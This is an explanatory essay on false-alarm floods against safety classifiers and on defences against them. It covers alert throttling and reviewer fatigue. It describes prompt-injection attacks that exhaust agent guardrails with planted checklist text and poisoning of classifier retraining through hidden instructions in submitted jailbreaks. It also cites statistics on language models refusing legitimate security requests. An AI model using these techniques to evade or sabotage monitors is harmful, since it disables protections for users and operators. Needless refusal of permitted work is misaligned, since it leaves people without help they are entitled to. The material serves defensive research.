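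The program Stick generated traffic to match the public rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, and caused over 450 alarms in two seconds. In testing, it also made a commercial detector, RealSecure 5.5, turn itself off, according to *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), a mailing-list message by Stick's author, Cortez Giovanni. Giovanni shared the program with the makers of such detectors before any public release. Within ten days of that message, RealSecure's maker had two fixes ready, according to a news report reproduced in *IDS Stress Test Utility called 'Stick'* (security curmudgeon, 2001).

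Giovanni proposed that detectors check whether an alarm made sense. Snort had raised alarms about single packets that belonged to no connection. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain that a new version of Snort ignored such packets, so an attacker had to send at least three packets instead of one and find a computer on the network that would answer. But some real attacks need only a single packet, so the detector couldn't require a connection every time.

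Tedesco and Aickelin's own method limits how many alarms reach the operator, using a token bucket. Tokens drop into a bucket at a steady rate, and the bucket holds only so many. Each notification uses up one token, and when the bucket is empty, further alarms cause no notification. With *b* for the size of the bucket and *r* for the number of new tokens per hour, the number of notifications in *t* hours is:

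notifications ≤ *b* + *r·t*

A bucket of 20 tokens that gains 5 an hour allows at most 20 + 5 × 24 = 140 notifications in a day. It lets a short burst through at once, which is useful because real emergencies can come in bursts too. If a flood lasts for days, it allows only 120 on each day after the first, because the bucket no longer starts full.

Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a recorded flood of 300,299 alarms that lasted 80 seconds. A token bucket filter that held 10 tokens and gained one per second reduced the number of alarms to 109. Those settings should let through at most 90, so the other 19 presumably came from kinds of alarm that the filter didn't cover.

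If everyone shares one bucket, an attacker's flood can use up the notifications and leave few for real alarms. In the running example, a single bucket of this size would let through at most 140 of 10,945 alarms, and only about 12 of those would be real. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, warn that plain throttling can drop important alarms and help an attacker hide. They gave each step of a possible break-in its own bucket, so that a flood of alarms about one step couldn't use up the notifications for another. This cut 300,741 alarms to 696, but they didn't test whether a real attack hidden in the flood would have been among the 696.

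Separate buckets also need to be the right size. Suppose each of the 50 clusters in the example has its own bucket of 20 tokens, refilled at 5 an hour. If each cluster's 100 messages arrive evenly over the day, about four an hour, no bucket runs out of tokens and the staff receive all 5,000 notifications. For near-identical messages, it is better to send one notification with a running count.

### Why the log should keep everything

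An operator can limit notifications fairly freely, since a missing one only delays a case, but should log every alarm, because a missing log entry can lose the case for good. After a flood, investigators need the full log to find a real message among the false ones, link the accounts that took part, and clear users who passed on a trigger without knowing it.

Storage is rarely a good reason to do otherwise. The flood that Tedesco and Aickelin recorded filled 472 megabytes. They calculated that storing the first alarm, a counter and the time between repeats would take 0.75 megabytes. That figure assumes identical alarms, and an attacker who varies them would make the log larger, but even 5,000 chat messages take up very little space. Privacy is the larger concern, since a log of self-harm alarms is extremely sensitive, and few people should have access to it.

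### Interrupted reviewers

A flood also interrupts reviewers in the middle of a case. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who deliberately interrupts control room operators at an industrial plant. In its example, the attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with a wrong password while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins raise so many alarms that the operators neglect the temperature alarm.

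The model assumes that false and real attacks arrive at random times, and that an alarm's label is only an uncertain sign of whether the attack is real. An operator may drop one case when a new alarm appears. Each alarm that arrives during an inspection adds stress, and beyond some point more stress makes the operator slower.

Huang and Zhu's remedy is to make some new alarms less noticeable, for example by turning off their sound or showing them in a pale colour, until the operator finishes the current case. In a simplified version, the operator drops the current case for every alarm that they notice. If alarms arrive at an average rate β, a case takes time *d*, and the system hides the next *m* alarms, the chance of having enough time to finish is:

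P(enough time) = Σ e^(−β*d*) (β*d*)ⁿ / *n*!, summed from *n* = 0 to *m*

Huang and Zhu's benchmark figures include an average of 15 seconds between false attacks and 20 seconds to inspect a serious real one. With these figures, the formula gives the operator a 26% chance of having enough time if the system hides nothing, 62% if it hides one alarm and 85% if it hides two. But nobody looks at the hidden alarms in real time, so hiding too many does more harm than good. The chance depends on β multiplied by *d*, so halving the time per case helps as much as halving the number of alarms. Showing reviewers the flagged passage and its source straight away can reduce the time per case.

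In simulations, a program that learned how many alarms to hide reduced the risk by as much as 20% compared with hiding none. The simulated operators behaved as the model assumed, and the program wasn't tested with real ones, so a real team might not see the same reduction. The basic advice is still easy to follow. A reviewer reading a teenager's conversation shouldn't see a new alarm pop up every few seconds. The most urgent kinds may have to interrupt, but an attacker who can choose an alarm's category would then choose an urgent one.

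### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

Many people assume that they do, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The evidence is mixed.

The closest experiment to alarm review is *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Volunteers at a university, many of them computing students, judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. In one group half the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were, close to the 84% on a normal day in the running example. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. When a typical member of that group passed alarms on, only 33% of them were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

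The typical member of each group caught around 85% of the real alarms. The averages were further apart, at 78% and 69%, but with only 51 people the difference could easily be chance. One participant in the group with more false alarms said they escalated many doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. In this experiment, false alarms made people slower and more cautious, not careless. But the task took less than an hour, and reviewers who have done the job for months may behave differently.

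Reviewers may, however, do worse when threats are very rare. The paper cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, with the clearest effect when 99% of the messages were harmless. It also cites a study by Dutt and colleagues in which people who trained on sets where 52% of the alarms were real later did better than those who trained on sets where 12% were. Reviewers might therefore benefit from practising on sets with plenty of real cases, even if their daily queue has few.

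A flood does more harm than the simple formula implies if it also slows reviewers down. If the 5,000 provoked alarms slowed the staff in the example by 10%, they would see 473 real alarms instead of 521.

Studies of working professionals also disagree. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 real-world warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the warning came, because they could see the aircraft on their screens. But student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* followed warnings less often as more of them were false. In a survey cited in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*,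 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, although a survey can't show how often this happened.

Research on tornado warnings is mixed too. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false warnings in a county in the south-eastern United States didn't predict whether residents took protective action, and that residents had little idea what that share was. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared places across the country from 1986 on, found that more false warnings in an area's recent past significantly increased deaths and injuries there, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Both results could be right, because the first study asked people what they do and the second counted casualties.

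How much a flood of false alarms harms an operator probably depends largely on whether the people who receive the alarms can check them. Air traffic controllers can, and so can a reviewer who sees the whole conversation. A parent who gets a short message saying that a child may be in danger cannot, and may stop taking such messages seriously after two or three false ones. Floods that reach only trained reviewers mainly take up their time, while those that reach the public may also destroy trust.

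### Exceptions that outlive the flood

Tired staff can also change the system. When one rule keeps raising false alarms, they usually add an exception, which an attacker may be able to use later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of intrusion-detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Exceptions lasted just as long when they applied to the collection's only rule for a particular kind of attack.

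Many exceptions were easy to abuse. Of those based on a program's location or name, 64.1% would apply to any program whose author picked the right file name. Nothing suggests that attackers caused these exceptions on purpose, but they could cause such exceptions with a flood. For example, if 5,000 messages quote a song lyric and staff tell the chatbot's classifier to ignore any message containing it, the classifier will raise no alarm when a teenager in danger quotes that lyric.

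An exception made during a flood should expire automatically, perhaps after a week, unless someone renews it. It should also depend on something the sender can't choose, such as a group of accounts the operator has already linked, not a phrase anyone can copy. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U call each exception in their data reasonable by itself, but nobody is responsible for removing them.

### Second checks that never finish

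An attacker can also use up the time of a language model that acts as a second check. *From Shield to Target* tested this on guardrails for AI agents, which are models that read an agent's inputs and decide whether its next action is safe. The agent has to wait for that decision before it can act.

The researchers planted text resembling a safety checklist in web pages and files that the agent would read. The guardrail treated the checklist as part of its task and kept filling it in. Its reasoning grew 13 to 63 times longer, depending on the model and the test. Six older methods, which mostly used puzzles or odd strings to distract a model, made the reasoning at most 1.2 times longer.

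In the worst case, one check in a system of several cooperating agents took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. On average, text planted in the same place made checks take eight times as long. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned document cut the system's output by 23.3% and left the other agents waiting for about two minutes.

The attack can also trigger alarms, though it can succeed without them. After reading text planted in a project's files, a programming agent began to rate ordinary actions as medium or high risk. Before that, it had rated none as high risk.

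A time limit is one possible defense. Researchers tried a 30-second limit on an agent that did ten shopping tasks on a test website. When the limit ran out, the system either failed open or failed closed.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Tokens per task used by the guardrail | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 793 | 1.3 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 31,203 | 35.3 |
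| Attack, then allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 2,409 | 22.3 |
| Attack, then block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 5,644 | 57.5 |

Failing open completed the most tasks, but only because it let actions proceed when their safety checks timed out. In one purchase, 10 of 11 checks timed out, and the agent filled in the payment details and placed the order without a safety review. An attacker who had also planted a harmful instruction would have had a good chance of getting it past the guardrail. Failing closed blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two completions means little, but the pattern of skipped checks and blocked actions is clear enough.

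The limit did cut the tokens per task by more than 80% in both cases, though steps took longer with blocking than with no limit, perhaps because the agent kept trying again. This reduction matters most when many users share one checker. Suppose 100,000 of the million daily messages go to a second check that takes two seconds, and 1,000 of them contain text that makes it take 63 times as long. That 1% of the checks adds 62% to the computing time, or only 4% if each check is limited to ten seconds.

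Limiting the resources each check can use keeps one poisoned document from taking capacity that other users need, but a check that reaches the limit ends without a verdict. A small classifier that sees only the user's request and the proposed action would be a sensible fallback, and the system could hold a payment for approval while the agent keeps reading pages. The system should also record which document was open when the check ran out of time, and set that document aside after a second failure. Sending every unfinished check to a person instead would give the attacker another way to flood the reviewers.

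The other defences the paper considered did poorly. A prompt-injection filter gave the planted text a score below 0.001, where 1 means a certain attack. The researchers also argue that a more capable guardrail makes the problem worse because it follows the false checklist more faithfully, but their results don't uniformly support this. On the shopping site, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 7 times as long as normal, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that doesn't reason at length, took about 28 times as long.

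ShieldAgent held up better than the other guardrails in the tests. Its developers had trained it to write a short analysis and then a verdict, and it normally stopped after about 170 tokens. The researchers could make it run longer only by forcing it to continue past the point where it would have stopped, which someone who can only plant text in a web page can't do. Training a second check to answer briefly may protect it better than cutting off a long answer, though a brief check may miss dangers that take more thought to see.

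## Retraining the classifier and testing the result

An exception makes a classifier ignore something, while retraining changes what it reacts to. Retraining can therefore remove the weakness behind a trigger, at least when the classifier misclassified harmless text. When the classifier misjudged the situation, as with the weapons passage in the spyware, retraining helps only if the training examples and the live classifier's input both record where each text came from.

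### Turning provoked alarms into training examples

After the self-harm classifier on the chatbot for teenagers flags 5,000 messages quoting a song lyric, the operator saves each message exactly as the classifier received it, along with its source, score and the classifier's version. Software merges near-copies so that one prank doesn't dominate the training set. Two reviewers then label the remaining messages without seeing each other's answers, since a real case may be among them. If they disagree on a message, the operator leaves it out of the training set.

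If 500 different messages remain and all are harmless, adding them to the training set would stop the false alarms. But it would also make the classifier miss a message from a teenager who quotes the lyric and adds a plan for tonight, as an exception for the lyric would.

The spam filter SpamBayes shows why, because its arithmetic is simple. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out how it scores a word. Let *s* be the share of dangerous training examples that contain the word, and *h* the share of harmless ones. Apart from a small correction for rare words:

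score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A score near 1 counts as evidence of danger and a score near 0 as evidence of harmlessness. Suppose a self-harm classifier built this way starts with 1,000 dangerous and 1,000 harmless examples, and a distinctive word from the lyric appears in 20 dangerous examples and 5 harmless ones.

| Examples added | Dangerous examples with the word | Harmless examples with the word | Score |
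|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 500 harmless messages with the lyric | 2.0% | 33.7% | 0.06 |
| 500 harmless and 500 dangerous messages with the lyric | 34.7% | 33.7% | 0.51 |

Adding only the harmless messages to the training data makes every distinctive word of the lyric strong evidence that nothing is wrong, and together these words can outweigh two or three alarming words at the end. Adding both kinds of message gives these words scores between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that SpamBayes ignores, so the classification depends on the rest of the message.

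Most operators don't have 500 real messages of the dangerous kind, so they have to write some. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes how the company Astroware AI did this with a language model to train a guard model of the same name. For each dangerous topic, the company generated harmless prompts with the same vocabulary but a different purpose, such as questions about fire investigation to go with requests about arson. Nearly half of the 1.26 million training examples are harmless prompts that come close to a forbidden subject. Another 17% are everyday requests, which correct false alarms on text that has nothing to do with danger.

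Neural networks don't use SpamBayes's formula, but one-sided examples mislead them too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne retrained the guard model Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and various sets of harmless ones. Some sets included 1,350 look-alikes, meaning harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne set each version's threshold to flag 1% of the same ordinary prompts. The first column of results covers 105 new harmful requests that a chatbot would have answered, so each miss matters.

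| Training examples | Harmful requests caught | Caught on 24 outside tests | Harmless questions with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 44% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 46% | 13.7% |
| The same, plus look-alikes | 4% | 33% | 9.6% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts in matching styles | 89% | 55% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus look-alikes | 91% | 44% | 8.3% |

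Adding the look-alikes to the plain training set cut detection from 42% to 4% and reduced false alarms by only four percentage points. The look-alikes shared a style of wording that the harmful examples lacked, so the model learned to treat that style as safe. Using the same styles in both the harmful and the harmless examples prevented this.

A tester who checked only the requests most like the training data would have missed the failure in the last row. Detection on those requests rose slightly, while the whole gain on outside tests disappeared. As a side effect of retraining, even the version with matching styles flagged far more harmless questions with alarming words than the original model did. Karne halved that rate to 4.8% by adding harmless requests that contained such words and by penalising changes to the original scores of harmless text.

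Adding only harmless examples can still work if the training set already contains their dangerous counterparts. *InjecGuard* added 1,000 harmless sentences containing words that its detector wrongly associated with prompt injection. Accuracy on harmless text with such words rose from 64% to 87%, and accuracy on attacks went from 76% to 77%. The training set already contained 15,666 attacks, which had presumably taught the detector those associations. The detector also had to be retrained from scratch, because continuing to train the existing model with the new sentences brought accuracy on the harmless text to only 68%.

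They found the words by feeding the detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noting which ones it classified as an attack. An operator can run the same check before an attacker does.

### How attackers exploit retraining

Anyone whose messages enter the training set has some influence over the next version of the classifier. In the poisoned fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker supplied both the questions and the refusals, but Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to control the labels.

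Researchers trained the spam filter SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They simulated an attacker who could send emails but not label them. The attacker filled emails with ordinary words, and the filter's owner correctly labelled all of these emails as spam. Retraining on them raised the spam scores of those words. When the attacker supplied 1% of the training emails, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, counting emails it marked "unsure" as well as those it marked as spam.

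At 2% of the training set, those emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other emails together, so a limit on length would have hampered this version of the attack. A second, less conspicuous version targeted one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and used words likely to appear in it. When the attacker added 300 emails to a training set of 5,000 and guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets, though the test had only 20.

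Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains one filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email, tests both on 50 other emails, and repeats this five times with different samples. If adding the email lowers accuracy too much, the operator leaves it out of the training data. In a small test, the defence caught every attack email of the first kind and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. On average, each of those attack emails reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam email reduced it by at most 4.4.

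The defence failed against the targeted version, because the damage appears only on an email that hasn't arrived yet. It would also be slow with a large guard model, which takes far longer to train than SpamBayes. An operator could instead test whole batches by retraining without the examples from one source and checking what changes. Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the thresholds after each retraining. Legitimate mail was no longer classified as spam, but almost all spam was classified as "unsure".

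*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported masses of spam as legitimate so that the filter would miss spam. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't say whether any of the attempts succeeded. He uses the term "feedback weaponisation" for the opposite tactic, in which people report good content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge.

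An attacker could also combine the two directions by provoking thousands of alarms on harmless messages and appealing every one. Each appeal would be truthful, but if the operator responds by adding only those messages to the training set, the classifier may stop flagging dangerous messages that resemble them.

Operators can quickly retrain a classifier with a method called Rapid Response. They collect jailbreaks that got past the classifier, have a language model write variations of them, and train the classifier on the results. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic has adopted this method. It also shows that an attacker can submit a working jailbreak with hidden instructions for the model that writes the variations. That model then produces harmless prompts of the attacker's choosing, which enter the training set as examples of jailbreaks.

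In tests on Llama Guard 4, 18 such submissions were enough to poison 1% of 6,000 training examples. The retrained classifier flagged 98% of harmless questions about professional law, compared with almost none after retraining on clean data. When the attacker targeted multiple-choice questions, the classifier flagged all of them. The damage can be largely confined to one subject. Across five single-subject attacks, the false positive rate averaged 77.8% on the targeted subject and 4.7% on the others.

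Huang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened the submissions, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker who needs 18 poisoned submissions to get through would have to submit about 175. The second defence replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to resist injected instructions, which cut the false positive rate on law questions from 98% to 0%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers expect an attacker who adapts to the new model to do better.

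### Trusted labels, limits on influence and a fixed test set

A complaint or an appeal should prompt a review of the message, and the operator's own reviewers should decide its label. Bursztein similarly warns against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly. Reviewers also have to check anything that software adds to the training data after their first review. In the attack on Rapid Response, the submissions were real jailbreaks, and the harmful change came when a model wrote variations of them. About 60 of the 3,000 generated examples were poisoned. A reviewer who read 150 of them at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a law exam question is easy to spot among jailbreaks.

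Limiting each source's share of the training data makes mass reporting less effective. Bursztein suggests capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. If 50 accounts sent the 5,000 messages with the song lyric, a cap of five per account would leave 250. As with caps on messages, the operator should apply one limit to accounts that appear linked. A cap wouldn't stop an attack that needs only 18 submissions, since 18 accounts could send one each.

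Each new version should have to pass a test that outsiders can't influence before it goes live. Bursztein calls this a golden dataset, a curated collection of attacks and normal content that every version must classify correctly. The operator should write or buy its contents, keep them secret and never add anything because a user submitted it. The dataset also has to stay separate from the training data. HaloGuard's developers, for example, kept all material derived from public benchmarks out of their final test set.

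A fixed test set goes out of date as people's language changes, so the operator also needs a second set that is regularly refreshed from recent traffic. Reviewers should label it as carefully as the fixed set, and a classifier that fails on the fixed set should still count as failing even if it does well on the recent one.

Testers should also break down the results by subject. Suppose law questions make up 0.5% of a service's harmless traffic and the normal false positive rate is 0.5%. A poisoned classifier that flags 98% of law questions would raise the overall rate only to about 1%. Testers would notice the problem immediately if the fixed set included twenty law questions.

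### Three false positive rates and a detection rate

An operator needs to measure false positives on ordinary traffic, on sensitive but harmless text, and under attack. All three rates would fall to zero if the classifier stopped raising alarms, so the operator also needs to measure the detection rate. To compare two versions fairly, the operator first sets their thresholds so that both have the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

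Results on sensitive but harmless text can differ greatly from results on ordinary traffic. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests to language models from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about analysing logs.

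Students who said they were authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). They may have asked for riskier things, so the researchers removed the statements from the same requests and resubmitted them. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. An operator therefore can't assume that a sentence about the user's role will prevent false alarms, and should include such sentences in the test.

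The exact percentages call for some caution because the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases. In a check of 200 answers, this method agreed with human judges 80% of the time but counted too many refusals. It classed 50% of the answers as refusals, while the judges classed 35%. The two published accounts also differ on what the 12.2% covers. The paper counts vague, unhelpful answers as refusals, while Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, says that counting such answers would raise the figure. Anyone who repeats the test should decide beforehand what counts as a refusal and have people check a sample.

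A good test set needs realistic requests from people who do sensitive work, such as nurses, lawyers and security analysts. Inserting alarming words into neutral sentences isn't enough. Campbell and colleagues found that suspicious words and statements of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of a request's whole meaning predicted them well.

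The test set should also include material from outside the operator's own collection. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) trained small prompt-injection detectors on attacks and harmless requests from the same applications. On matching test sets, the detectors missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of harmless requests. But they correctly classified only 79% of NotInject, InjecGuard's collection of harmless sentences with suspicious words.

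To measure the rate under attack, the operator should keep some old triggers out of the training set, then have a team search for new ones against the retrained version. Replaying triggers used in training isn't enough, because the new version has already learned from them. The team should get about as many queries as a determined outsider could make, and report its success rate and the number of queries it used.

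### How many messages a test needs

Suppose a team tries one kind of attack 300 times and never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the team can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level after *n* trials without a success is about 3/*n*. This limit applies only to the kind of attack the team tried, and it assumes the trials are independent, so 300 small variations on one failed trigger would count as closer to one trial than to 300.

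Detecting a change in a low false positive rate takes far more messages. Let *p*₁ be the old rate and *p*₂ the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists, each version needs about this many harmless messages:

*n* = 7.84 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Reliably detecting a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 1% takes about 4,700 messages per version. The old version would flag about 24 of them and the new one about 47. With only 500 messages, the old version would produce two or three false alarms and the new one five, a difference that could easily be luck. If the rate starts at 0.05%, reliably detecting a doubling takes about 47,000 messages per version.

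Testing for a drop in the detection rate from 95% to 90% takes only about 430 dangerous messages per version, but these are harder to collect. The formula assumes that each version is tested on separate messages. If both versions classify the same messages, fewer are usually enough, because the tester can focus on those where the results differ.

### Releasing the new version in stages

A version that passes every test may still behave differently on live traffic. Bursztein recommends a dark launch, in which the new version classifies real messages alongside the old one but has no effect on users. Reviewers can then read a sample of the messages that the two versions classify differently. Next, the operator might use the new version for 1% of users. On a service with a million messages a day, that is about 10,000 messages daily, so a rise in false alarms from 0.5% to 1% would probably show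 within a day.

The old version should keep judging the same messages during this trial. Otherwise, someone could make a good new version look bad by flooding the service that day.

The operator should decide in advance what result would end the trial, and keep the old model, its threshold and its training data ready to restore. Restoring the model alone isn't enough if the next retraining uses the same poisoned examples. After restoring the old version, the operator can retrain repeatedly, leaving out a different recent batch each time, until the fault disappears.

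### Telling an attack from a change in traffic

False alarms also rise for innocent reasons, such as a news story, a new school year or a new group of customers. No single sign shows whether a rise is deliberate, but several together usually indicate the cause.

| What to check | Suggests an attack | Suggests an ordinary shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A few new or linked accounts cause most of the extra alarms | Many established accounts cause a few each |
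| Content | The messages share an odd fragment, image or document | The messages share a subject but use different words |
| Earlier messages | A series of near-copies with rising scores | No such series |
| Timing | A sudden start with no outside event | A rise that follows news, holidays or a product launch |
| Real dangers | The number stays the same while false alarms rise | Real and false alarms often rise together |
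| Victims | One customer, competitor or subject suffers most | The effect spreads across similar users |
| After a fix | New variations appear soon afterwards | The alarms stay down |

When innocent people pass on a trigger, such as an altered photograph, the accounts show the pattern in the right-hand column, so the operator should always check the content as well. An attacker who found the trigger on a surrogate model also leaves no earlier series of near-copies.

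Poisoning changes the classifier rather than the messages it receives, so the operator can test for it by running the previous version on the newly flagged messages. If the previous version flags them too, the traffic has changed. If only the new version flags them, and the alarms concentrate on one subject or format, the operator should check the latest training data first. None of the flagged messages should go into the next training set until the operator knows the cause.
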